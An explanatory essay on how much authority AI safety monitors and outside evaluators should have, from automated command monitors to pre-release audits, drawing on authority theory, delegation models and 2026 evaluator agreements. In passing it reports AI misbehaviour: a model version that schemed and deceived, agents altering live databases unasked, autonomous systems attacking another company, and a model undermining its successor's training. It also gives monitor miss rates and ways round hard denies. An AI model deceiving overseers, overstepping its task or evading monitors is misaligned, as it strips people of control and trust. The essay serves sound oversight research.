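# Binding and Advisory Verdicts: What Authority Should AI Safety Monitors Have?

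## Monitors, verdicts and the people who act on them

An AI safety monitor is a person, body or automated system that watches an AI system and rules on whether it may act or continue, or whether its developer may release it. Developers rely on monitors because they cannot yet guarantee that their systems will behave as intended. Monitors are most needed for agents, which are AI systems that work through long tasks by themselves, running commands, editing files and using the web. The AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, describes monitors in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) as one of the main ways to stop an agent before it does damage.

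After a monitor gives a verdict, someone still has to decide what happens next. An engineer may think a halt was a mistake, and a company's board may think an evaluator was too cautious. Such disagreements raise the question of whether the verdict should settle the matter or only inform the people who decide. Philosophers and constitutional lawyers were debating versions of this question about authority long before there were AI systems to monitor.

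A *verdict* is a monitor's ruling on whether an action, a run or a release may go ahead. The *decision-maker* is whoever would decide if there were no monitor, such as an engineer, a company board, a regulator or a legislature. A verdict is *binding* if the decision-maker must follow it without deciding the question afresh, and *advisory* if the decision-maker may weigh it and reject it. An *override* is an authorized decision to act against a verdict in a particular case. An engineer who restarts a halted agent overrides the monitor only if she has permission to restart it; doing so with a colleague's password is disobedience. A binding verdict can still be overridden if the rules let someone other than the decision-maker set it aside.

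### Two kinds of monitor

Automated monitors rule on single actions, or on a run of actions, within seconds. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one that oversees Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Before the agent runs a command that could do real damage, a second model reads the user's messages and the commands the agent has issued. It does not see the agent's explanations, because the designers worried that a persuasive excuse could sway the result. A quick first check flags anything doubtful, and a slower second check reasons about what was flagged. If the monitor blocks the command, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, the agent stops and the matter goes to a human.

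Monitors of this sort have spread quickly. They are now the main form of oversight for the agents that AI developers run internally, according to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026).

The other kind of monitor is a body of people that rules on a whole model, or on a company's practices, over weeks. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* surveys current proposals, including independent auditors for particular uses of AI, private organisations that certify models against set requirements, a government body that approves systems before release, and outside assessors who work inside the company, an arrangement that OpenAI agreed to pilot in 2026. A company's internal safety committee is another example. The AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* uses "monitoring" only for oversight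 while a system is in use, and calls it "auditing" before deployment and "investigating" after an incident. In the wider sense of the term, an auditor who rules on a release is also a monitor.

How far people should defer to a verdict depends partly on whether it comes from an automated monitor or an evaluator. An automated monitor issues thousands of verdicts, so its makers can measure how often it is wrong. An evaluator issues only a handful a year, but it can consider objections, ask for more tests and change its verdict.

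### Observing and intervening

Writers on AI policy often conflate the ability to watch an AI system with the ability to stop it. Manheim and Homewood (2025) try to distinguish the two in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*. They start from research on company boards, which defines control as the capacity to "initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action" and oversight as watching over what others do without doing it oneself. They then define control as operational, working before or during a system's use, and oversight as either a matter of policy and governance or something that happens afterwards. A sandbox that cuts an agent off from the internet and a shutdown procedure are both forms of control, while audits, accident reports and legal liability are forms of oversight.

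They add that oversight can prevent harm only with the help of control. An alarm that detects odd behaviour prevents nothing until a person or mechanism acts on it. Similarly, an evaluator testing a model before release can find a fault, but only the developer can hold the model back.

Not everyone uses the words this way. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) counts real-time intervention as one layer of oversight, and gives the example of a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on a patient. Manheim and Homewood would classify the correction itself as control, but they concede that the classification depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. An inspector who rejects faulty goods at the end of an automated production line can count as an outside check on the machinery, or as one component of a larger system that includes both. An automated monitor can also be described in either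 way.

A verdict by itself is a form of observation, and it gains force when a mechanism or a rule backs it. Either can exist without the other. A program may halt an agent at once but leave the engineer free to restart it, so the verdict takes effect immediately but is still advisory. A contract may oblige a board to follow an evaluator who cannot stop the release, which makes the verdict binding without any mechanism to enforce it. Manheim and Homewood mention a practical reason for the first arrangement, which is that harm sometimes arrives faster than people can understand what is happening and react. Halting the agent first gives people time to investigate before deciding whether to restart it.

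### The agent case and the release case

Two imagined cases illustrate the question. In the *agent case*, a company has an agent tidying up the software behind its online shop. Partway through, the agent starts changing the structure of the live database that holds customers' orders, and an automated monitor halts it. The engineer on duty reads the log and concludes that the change is harmless because it only adds an empty column. Other work is waiting on the task, and the engineer could resume it with one keystroke. The monitor has processed every command in the run, but the engineer knows, or believes they know, things that the commands don't show, such as when the company last backed up the database.

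All of this is plausible. Anthropic's log of agent misbehaviour includes attempts to restructure a live database when the user had not intended it. The pause and restart resemble those in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes a monitor the company built to follow an agent's whole run. It can pause the session and alert the user, who examines what happened and may let the agent continue if the alarm was false. The verdict is therefore advisory, and the person whose work was interrupted decides whether it was mistaken. Anthropic is stricter about one class of action. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes "hard denies", which cover actions such as sending a company's code or passwords to an outside address. The monitor blocks these actions even if the user approves them. The user can still switch off the monitored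 mode or run the command by hand, so a hard deny makes these actions harder but doesn't fully prevent them.

In the *release case*, an outside evaluator spends several weeks testing a new model and concludes that it deceives people so often that the company should not release it. The board reads the findings, decides that the tests were artificial and that the company's own safeguards will be adequate, and wants to release on schedule.

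Something close to this happened with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Apollo Research, a British firm that tests models for deception, examined an early version and advised against deploying it "either internally or externally". Anthropic printed the advice in its safety report on the model. It replied that its own staff had seen much the same behaviour, and it called the increase over an earlier model highly concerning. But it attributed most of the problem to that version's readiness to follow harmful instructions from whoever set it up, a fault Anthropic had not yet fixed. It also noted that Apollo had told the model in most of the tests to pursue some goal "at any cost", and that details such as made-up company names made the absolute level of risk hard to judge.

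Anthropic then released a later version. It had no results from Apollo's tests on that version, and relied on similar scenarios of its own to conclude that the behaviour was now roughly in line with other models on the market. Anthropic did not flatly override Apollo, because it did not release the version Apollo had advised against, but it did decide for itself whether the objection had been met. An advisory verdict leaves that decision to the developer, whereas the rules for a binding verdict would have to specify who makes it.

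### Needless stops and misses

A monitor's verdict can be wrong in two ways. It can halt something harmless, which is a *needless stop* (a false alarm), or let something harmful through, which is a *miss*. Changing a given monitor's settings to reduce one error tends to increase the other.

Anthropic's figures for its two checks show a trade-off between blocking harmless actions and missing dangerous ones. On 10,000 commands from its employees' real work, the quick first check alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. Adding the slower second check cut this to 0.4%. But on a set of 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in practice, it raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the 17% (about nine actions) is a rough estimate, though Anthropic calls it the honest figure.

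Even if a monitor stops only a small share of harmless commands, most of its stops can be false alarms when dangerous commands are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one command in a thousand is dangerous. Out of 100,000 commands, 100 are dangerous, and at these rates the monitor stops 83 of them. It also stops 0.4% of the 99,900 harmless ones, or about 400, so roughly five stops in six are false alarms. If one command in a hundred were dangerous, about two stops in three would be justified. An engineer in the first situation who assumes that each alarm is false will usually be right, but will eventually approve a command that destroys the database.

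The harm done by a needless stop depends on what follows it. In Anthropic's design, it usually leads to one retry, because the agent looks for another route. A pause that waits for a person is more disruptive, and OpenAI, which made the first version of its monitor deliberately cautious, has since been adjusting it to interrupt less. In the release case, a needless stop might cost a company months of sales, and a miss might do irreversible harm. Error rates are also far harder to obtain for release decisions, because if the board obeys and the model stays in the laboratory, nobody learns whether it would have done harm.

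### Accuracy, duty and power

People arguing about monitors tend to conflate three questions: whether the monitor is likely to be right, whether the decision-maker ought to obey it, and whether it can force the decision-maker to obey. Answering one of these questions does not settle the other two.

Some automated monitors are now accurate enough to have a good claim to authority. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request for permission with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. The result is weaker evidence about the agent case than it might seem, because the testers were clicking through routine requests in a test environment, whereas the engineer has an alarm to look into and a database to lose. Every planted command was also dangerous,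 so the study didn't compare how often the testers and the monitor stop safe commands, and the engineer suspects a needless stop. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Even if a monitor were much more accurate than the decision-maker, that alone would not oblige the decision-maker to obey it. A grandmaster watching two amateurs play chess knows the best move better than either of them but has no right to make it. Something else has to connect the monitor's skill to the decision-maker's obligations, and philosophers disagree about what that is.

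Credible warnings often get no visible response. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by the Belfer Center in November 2026, reviewed 449 evaluation reports and identified 179 findings that pointed to a significant risk. For 154 of them (86%), it found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly tied to the finding. Some companies may have fixed the fault without saying so, which the method could not detect. Governments also rarely responded. Of a wider set of 211 adverse findings, 40 left some documented trace in policy, and only one case involved binding action.

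A company can also comply without a formal command. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that in June 2026, after a request from the Trump administration, OpenAI limited early access to GPT-5.6 to customers the US government had cleared. OpenAI's compliance does not show that the government had judged the danger correctly, or that OpenAI had a duty to do as it asked.

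Philosophers have terms for this gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004, revised 2025) separates authority in fact, or *de facto* authority, from *legitimate* authority. A state has authority in fact when it keeps public order and people generally obey it, because many of them, or at least its officials, believe it has the right to rule. Legitimate authority is the right itself, though sociologists following Max Weber often use "legitimate" for what people accept as rightful. Authority in fact therefore requires belief as well as power. The government had authority in fact over OpenAI if the company complied because it thought the government was entitled to ask, but only power if it complied for fear of what the government might do next. A program that halts an agent has a simpler kind of power, and acquires authority in fact only when engineers leave its halts in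 place because they think they should.

Legitimate authority can have a weaker or a stronger sense. In the weaker sense, whoever holds it is justified in issuing and enforcing orders, but nobody need have a duty to comply. In the stronger sense, the orders create duties. A company could be justified in installing a monitor that halts agents while its engineers remain free to restart them. Calling the monitor's verdict binding means claiming authority in the stronger sense, so that a halt gives the engineers a duty to leave the agent stopped. Philosophers developed these ideas for states and citizens, and applying them to a safety committee or a piece of software requires a separate argument.

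Authority can also be theoretical or practical. A *theoretical* authority gives people reasons to believe something, as a doctor does with a diagnosis, while a *practical* authority gives them reasons to act. Apollo's report on Claude Opus 4 addressed both belief and action. Apollo found that the early version schemed and deceived at high rates, and it recommended that Anthropic not deploy that version. A board could accept every such finding and still release the model because it judged that the benefits outweighed the risks. It could also doubt the findings but hold the model back because it had promised to abide by the evaluator's ruling.

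An advisory verdict needs only the first sort of authority, but a binding one needs the second. Most theorists hold that this second sort gives people a reason to act because of who issued the order, whatever the order says. The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff held that people obey an order only when they carry it out because of who gave it. Joseph Raz went further and held that such an order replaces some of the reasons a person would otherwise weigh. Others, including Heidi Hurd, think practical authority is incoherent and treat political authorities as experts on what people already have reason to do. If they are right, the monitor's halt can give the engineer strong evidence that restarting the agent would be wrong, but it cannot make restarting the agent wrong.

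## Degrees of binding force, from notice to final veto

An evaluator that finds a model unsafe may have only the right to send its report to the company's board, or it may have the power to keep the model off the market permanently. Most arrangements fall between these extremes, so it helps to treat "advisory" and "binding" as two ends of a scale. The table lists six grades in order of increasing force and applies each to the release of a model.

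| Grade | What the decision-maker must do | In the release case |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Receive the verdict before acting | The evaluator sends its report before launch. The board need not open it. |
| Duty to consider | Take the verdict into account | The board discusses the report, records the discussion and votes as it likes. |
| Duty to answer publicly ("comply or explain") | Follow the verdict or publish reasons for rejecting it | The board may release the model if it publishes its reply to the finding. |
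| Suspensive verdict | Wait for a fixed time, or until a named body has reconsidered | The board cannot release the model for 90 days, or until its safety committee has met again. |
| Binding unless overridden | Follow the verdict unless a named body sets it aside on stated grounds | The board must hold the model back unless, say, a regulator finds that the delay would be more dangerous. |
| Final veto | Follow the verdict, which nobody can set aside in this case | The model stays in the laboratory until the evaluator changes its mind. |

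Notice, a duty to consider and a duty to answer are all advisory, because the board can still release the model. Early notice can matter, because a board that hears of a fault a month before launch can postpone, whereas one that hears on the day has probably promised the model to customers. A duty to consider is hard to enforce, since outsiders can check that a discussion took place but not that anyone listened. A duty to answer, called "comply or explain" in British rules on company boards, avoids this problem by requiring an explanation that outsiders can read. But if no customer, investor or regulator reacts to a weak explanation, the board loses nothing by giving one.

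A suspensive verdict binds for as long as it lasts, and its force depends largely on how it ends. If the hold expires automatically, the board only has to wait. If it lasts until a named body has reconsidered, that body can block the release by never meeting. In the agent case, a suspensive halt might stop the agent until a second engineer has read the log, which could take ten minutes.

The force of a verdict that binds unless overridden depends on who can override it and on what grounds. The evaluator keeps most of the power if only a regulator can override the verdict, and only to avert a greater danger. But if the board itself can override it whenever it thinks release is in the company's interest, the verdict is effectively advisory. Canadian legislatures have a similar power to override many of the rights that courts enforce.

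### Ways round a verdict

Overriding a verdict differs from appealing it. A board can override an evaluator without thinking the evaluator made a mistake. It might accept that the model deceives people but still release the model because it thinks the benefits outweigh the harm. An appeal panel decides whether the evaluator applied its standards correctly. If the panel finds that the evaluator misread the test results, it replaces the verdict, and the board then follows the new one.

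The board might also change the monitor's rules, for instance by raising the rate of deception at which the evaluator must object, or replace the evaluator. These are legitimate powers for somebody to have, since standards go out of date and some monitors are bad at their work. But using either can have the same effect as an override. Suppose a contract gives the evaluator a final veto but lets the company end the contract on a week's notice. If the board dislikes the verdict, it can end the contract and hire a more lenient evaluator to repeat the review.

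A verdict therefore binds less the easier it is to get around. Under Anthropic's hard denies, for example, a user cannot approve a blocked command but can still leave the monitored mode. A contract can narrow such gaps by applying new rules only to later releases and by keeping the evaluator in place until the parties have settled the current release.

### Binding on "stop", advisory on "go"

A monitor's verdict to stop can have different force from its verdict to proceed. An evaluator's "stop" might oblige the board to hold the model back, while its "go" leaves the board free to decide either way. Release then requires the agreement of both the evaluator and the board.

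This arrangement reduces misses and increases needless stops. Suppose the evaluator and the board, judging independently, would each let through 20% of dangerous models and stop 10% of safe ones. If either can stop a release, only 4% of dangerous models get through, but 19% of safe ones are stopped. Independence is a generous assumption, because the board reads the evaluator's report, and directors who see a "go" may stop looking for problems themselves. In that case the second check adds little protection, and the "go" has more influence on the decision than the rules give it.

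A "go" verdict can also be binding. When a court orders a prisoner's release, the prison governor must comply. A binding "go" makes sense where people fear needless stops more than missed dangers, so it suits decisions about personal liberty better than decisions about releasing a potentially dangerous model.

### Formal and real authority

Rules do not determine who actually decides. The economics paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. In its model, a superior and a subordinate each put effort into learning which of several projects is worth doing. If the superior learns the answer, she picks the project she prefers, whatever the subordinate proposed. If she learns nothing, she approves the proposal, because doing nothing or choosing blindly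 would probably be worse. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority.

Superiors with too many subordinates or too little time lose control this way. Aghion and Tirole give the example of company directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved, and by then can do little except approve it. A board with no technical staff might defer to an advisory evaluator for the same reason.

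The comparison is limited because the ignorant superior in the model has no preferred alternative to the proposal, while a board that receives a "stop" usually prefers to launch as planned. Urgency makes the superior more likely to approve the subordinate's proposal, but it would push the engineer towards restarting the agent against the monitor's verdict. Ignorance and haste therefore give a monitor real authority only if the decision-maker has no strong wish to go ahead.

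Credit scoring in Germany is a case of advice that works like a decision. SCHUFA, a private company, calculates scores for how likely people are to repay loans and passes them to lenders. After a lender turned down a woman known in court proceedings as OQ, she asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

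European data-protection law gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions significantly affect them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered whether a credit score could be such a decision when a bank formally decided whether to lend. The German court that referred the case had found that too low a score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The CJEU held that when a lender draws strongly on the score in this way, calculating the score is itself a decision. Otherwise, borrowers could not get an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA, the agency that calculated the score, would not owe them one because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had reached the score.

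The ruling concerns individuals and their data, so it would not cover a board's choice about a model. It also relied on the German court's description of how lenders behaved. But the same problem can arise when a company always follows an evaluator's advice. Anyone who wants to challenge the outcome will need the evaluator's reasons, because the board may have none of its own.

NASA's space shuttle programme illustrates the opposite case, a formal veto that managers routinely waived. In July 1985, after finding erosion in a seal on a booster rocket, NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches. No shuttle could fly until engineers had resolved the problem or a manager had waived the constraint. The manager of the booster project waived it for six launches in a row. On the next flight, in January 1986, a booster seal failed and the shuttle *Challenger* broke apart, killing all seven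 people aboard. The presidential commission that investigated found that the senior officials who approved the launch had not known about the constraint or the waivers. The constraint was formally stronger than SCHUFA's score, which no bank was obliged to follow, but it did not prevent any of these launches.

Aghion and Tirole warn that a count of overrides must be corrected for self-censorship before it can measure real authority, because subordinates don't propose what they expect to be refused. If a board has never overridden its safety committee, the committee may be powerful, or it may have learned which verdicts to avoid.

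Formal authority also affects how hard people work to find things out. Suppose an evaluator values its own preferred outcome at 1, the board's preferred outcome at 0.6 and no outcome at 0, and the board works out its own answer half the time. If the board has the final say, the evaluator's research matters only when the board has no answer, so discovering the answer is worth 0.5 to the evaluator. If the evaluator has the final say, discovering the answer is worth 0.7, because it also improves the outcome from 0.6 to 1 when the board does have an answer. Aghion and Tirole call this extra effort *initiative*, and weigh it against the superior's loss of control.

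They also consider an intermediate arrangement, *contingent delegation*, in which the subordinate acts without approval and the superior can reverse the decision only at a high cost. Suppose overriding a verdict costs a company the equivalent of $5 million in delay and outside review. The company would accept a needless stop that cost it $2 million but override one that cost it $50 million. This deters overrides when little is at stake. But the company would be deciding by how much it stands to gain, which doesn't indicate whether the evaluator was wrong, and the most valuable releases may well be of the most capable models.

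Binding power can also reduce what a monitor learns. In the model, a subordinate whose aims differ enough from the superior's withholds information if the superior can use it to overrule him. An evaluator with a veto would be like the superior, and the company's engineers would have a reason to tell it less than they would tell an adviser. A contract that grants a veto therefore also needs to guarantee access to information.

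### What advice achieves elsewhere

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and serious accidents in other kinds of transport. It cannot order anyone to adopt its safety recommendations, but according to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, recipients have carried out 82% of the more than 13,000 recommendations the board has closed since 1967. In 2025 it closed 113 with an acceptable response and 12 with an unacceptable one. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* page gives lower counts for the same year, 67 and 9, but a similar proportion.

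The 82% figure makes the record look somewhat better than it is, because it excludes recommendations that are still open, and closing one usually takes several years. At the end of 2025, 197 recommendations to federal transport agencies and the Coast Guard were open with responses that the NTSB considered unacceptable. Results also vary by recipient. According to a journalism centre's count, reported by the trade magazine *Trains* in *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026), the railway regulator had acted on just five of 81 recommendations.

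The federal transport department must answer the NTSB's safety recommendations. Under the U.S. Code's *Secretary of Transportation's responses to safety recommendations*, the secretary has 90 days to state in writing whether the department will adopt a recommendation in full, adopt part of it or refuse. This kind of duty exposes a refusal but does not prevent it. For example, the NTSB asked the Federal Aviation Administration to define "aerial work" in its regulations so that operators could not stretch an exception meant for businesslike flights such as surveying. The agency replied that its guidance to inspectors was enough and that it would do nothing more. The NTSB disagreed but could only close the recommendation as "unacceptable action".

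The collision of an army helicopter with an airliner near Washington in January 2025, which killed 67 people, led to both quick and slow responses. That March the NTSB issued urgent recommendations about helicopter and airliner routes that were dangerously close, and the transportation secretary acted on them immediately. The full investigation ended in early 2026 with 50 recommendations, many of which needed more than one official's consent. Six months later Homendy (2026), in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*, complained that many of the serious safety gaps were no closer to being addressed and that Congress had not passed a final bill. In November Walsh (2026), in *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*, reported that House and Senate negotiators had agreed on key reforms, including requirements for equipment that receives the positions of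 nearby aircraft, but were still negotiating the provisions on military flights.

The NTSB's influence also extends beyond its formal recommendations, because some operators act before it issues any. After a light rail vehicle overran its stopping point in Norristown, Pennsylvania, the operator worked with investigators and cut the speed limit on the approach to end-of-line stations from 15 to 5 miles an hour.

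Judging by the Belfer Center's review, AI evaluators have had less visible success than the NTSB. The two records measure different things, but one plausible reason for the gap is the legal duty to reply to the NTSB. Another is that the NTSB usually makes recommendations after people have died, while evaluators warn of harm that may never happen.

Meta created the Oversight Board, a group of outside experts, to review its decisions about users' posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta must carry out a ruling to remove or restore a post unless doing so would break the law. On general policy, the board can only make recommendations, and Meta must reply publicly. In 2023, the board ruled that Meta should take down a video in which Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, threatened his opponents with violence. It also recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but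 declined to suspend the accounts.

The NTSB has a similar division of powers. It only advises on safety rules, but it issues binding decisions on appeals from pilots and mechanics whose certificates the aviation regulator has suspended or revoked. Both bodies can make binding decisions in particular cases but only advise on general rules. One likely reason is that a mistaken ruling on one post or one pilot does limited damage. A release verdict is harder to classify because it formally concerns a single case, but blocking a company's main model could disrupt its plans for a year, and wrongly permitting the release could harm millions of people.

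### A model of delegation and advice

Advice can fail even if the decision-maker takes it seriously, because an adviser with different aims has a reason to exaggerate. In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) compares asking a better-informed agent for advice with letting that agent decide. He finds that letting the agent decide is better as long as the conflict of aims is not too large relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty.

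Suppose an evaluator discovers how tightly a company needs to restrict a new model, on a scale from 0 (no restrictions) to 1 (no access at all). Call the right level *m*, and suppose the board initially considers every value equally likely. If the board chooses level *y*, it loses (*y* − *m*)², so large errors are disproportionately bad. The evaluator is more cautious and wants *m* + *b*, and both sides know that this bias *b* is 0.1.

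A board with no information does best to choose 0.5, for an average loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. If it delegates, the evaluator always chooses 0.1 more than the board would like, and the loss is *b*², or 0.01.

Advice is more complicated. If the board believed whatever number the evaluator reported, the evaluator would add 0.1. If the board then subtracted 0.1, the evaluator would add more, so the board cannot trust any exact figure. A vaguer report can be credible. Suppose the evaluator reports only "low" or "high", with the dividing line at *a*. The board responds with the midpoint of the range, which is *a*/2 for "low" and (1 + *a*)/2 for "high". The evaluator will report honestly only if it is indifferent between the two responses when *m* is exactly *a*. Its ideal level, *a* + *b*, must then lie halfway between them:

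*a* + *b* = (1 + 2*a*)/4, which gives *a* = 1/2 − 2*b* = 0.3.

The board therefore chooses 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". The average squared error within a range is its length squared, divided by 12. Weighting the two ranges by their probabilities gives a loss of (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031, which equals 1/48 + *b*². A report with three categories would be more informative, but it is credible only if *b* is below 1/12, which is not the case here. The board thus loses about three times as much by taking advice as by delegating.

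In this example, delegation beats advice whenever the bias is below 0.25, the point at which advice stops conveying any information. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* argues that when aims diverge further, advice can be better than delegation over some range of disagreement if a senior official with the opposite bias filters a junior's report before it reaches the minister. Dessein also finds that keeping a veto over the agent's choice usually leaves the decision-maker worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. This counts against the board delegating the choice of restrictions while keeping a right to reject the result.

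The advantage of delegation depends on having many levels to choose from. Suppose instead that the board must either release the model or hold it back. The board would hold it back if *m* were above 0.5, and the evaluator would if *m* were above 0.4. *m* averages 0.7 when the evaluator advises holding back and 0.2 when it advises release. If the board's losses grow in proportion to the distance of *m* from 0.5, it should follow the advice in both cases, and the outcome is the same as under delegation. On this reasoning, a sensible board doesn't need to bind itself to a yes-or-no verdict. The case for binding it has to rest on something else, such as the board's overconfidence in its own judgement or a difference between its interests and the public's.

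Before delegating, the board also needs to know roughly how biased the evaluator is. If the bias were 0.3 instead of 0.1, the loss from delegation would be 0.09, slightly more than the loss from deciding with no information. A board that gave binding power to an evaluator whose bias it didn't know could therefore do worse than one with no evaluator.

The other large assumption is that the board cannot check what the evaluator tells it. Aghion and Tirole call such information *soft*, and call it *hard* if the other side can verify it. If the evaluator publishes test results that establish *m* beyond doubt, the board can choose *y* = *m* and lose nothing, which is better for the board than delegating. A cautious evaluator would not gain by withholding its results, because the board would take silence as a sign that the model needed few restrictions.

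Real test results are open to interpretation, so the board will make errors in reading them. If its typical error is *s*, it loses about *s*², and publication is better than delegation whenever *s* is smaller than the evaluator's bias. The argument for delegation is therefore strongest when the board cannot understand the evidence or the evaluator cannot share it. The argument was weak for Claude Opus 4, because Anthropic and Apollo largely agreed about the behaviour but disagreed about what to do about it.

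These are all losses to the board. If the public prefers the stricter level that the evaluator wants, the public loses nothing from delegation. A perfectly informed board would still choose restrictions that were too loose by 0.1, because publishing the evidence informs the board without changing what it wants.

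## What AI evaluators and auditors can order today

Outside evaluators gained far more access to AI companies in the autumn of 2026, but little power over them. The agreements Anthropic and OpenAI have announced mainly set what an evaluator may see and publish, and leave decisions about training and release to the companies. The power to stop a model comes mainly from European law and from a committee of the foundation that controls OpenAI.

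### The pledges of September 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every leading developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and committed Anthropic to doing so at once (quoted in SE Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check that the company kept to its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom banking regulators sometimes place among a bank's staff. The evaluators would have similar access but less power, because a bank supervisor belongs to an agency that can order the bank to stop an unsafe practice, whereas the evaluators would observe and report.

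On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), he made the promise after details emerged of how OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord creates no legal rules, although *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI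 Safety* (Free Press Journal) calls it "morally binding" and says federal legislation may follow.

According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the signatories pledged "to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators". They did not promise to follow their auditors' rulings, so a company could keep the pledge in full and still reject everything its auditors recommended.

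### METR's terms at Anthropic

Anthropic gave the first such access to METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices with company equipment. By then, METR had spent two months studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks and included about fifteen staff interviews. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

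Anthropic gave METR deep but limited access. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR saw test scores for unreleased models and internal measurements from training, and could question the researchers who understood them. Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself and was not given the chance.

Evaluators' rights to publish have grown considerably. METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements, and asked people in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* not to call that work an audit. METR had no right to share its findings outside the companies, and nobody had formally agreed that the findings would inform a release. Even in 2026, Anthropic could at first veto publication of a METR review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes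 settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under those terms, although Anthropic made no redactions and they changed none of their conclusions.

The October terms removed the veto (Boero 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*). Anthropic can still redact non-public information, but METR can disclose the redactions and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material.

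These terms mostly concern what the evaluator may say, so they are hard to place on the scale from notice to final veto, which ranks what a company must do when it receives a verdict. In practice, METR can give Anthropic notice and then inform the public. Publicity may embarrass a company into replying, but that pressure is weaker than a duty to "comply or explain".

### OpenAI's first four assessors

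OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on 16 November 2026 that four organisations would work inside the company, each under separate terms: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit research laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models.

Transluce set out the conditions of its work in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks from early December, its staff can examine the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. They can use a few models, including at least one internal OpenAI model, and read the models' unedited reasoning. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for further access. Transluce controls what its report says, but OpenAI sees it before publication and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce will publish which of its requests OpenAI declined and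 can disclose whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

Transluce cannot publish any results about internal-only models. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release. For example, a misaligned model might interfere with the training of its successor. The Hugging Face attack also arose well before outsiders would usually test a model. If Apollo is right, the limit on publishing is a serious gap, because Transluce could tell OpenAI's leaders about such a problem but not the public.

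Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are investigating whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them, and whether OpenAI would notice. Under the publication terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can use what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

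Suppose an engineer mentions to an Apollo researcher that a monitor was down for a week. If Apollo has access to the logs, it could look for the gap and publish what it found. Otherwise, it must ask OpenAI to confirm the outage. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it cannot publish what the engineer said.

METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run, and has provisionally agreed to a second assessment of the company's monitors. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use it to make safety improvements. Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work.

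None of the published terms lets assessors stop a run or a release. Critics have focused on access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

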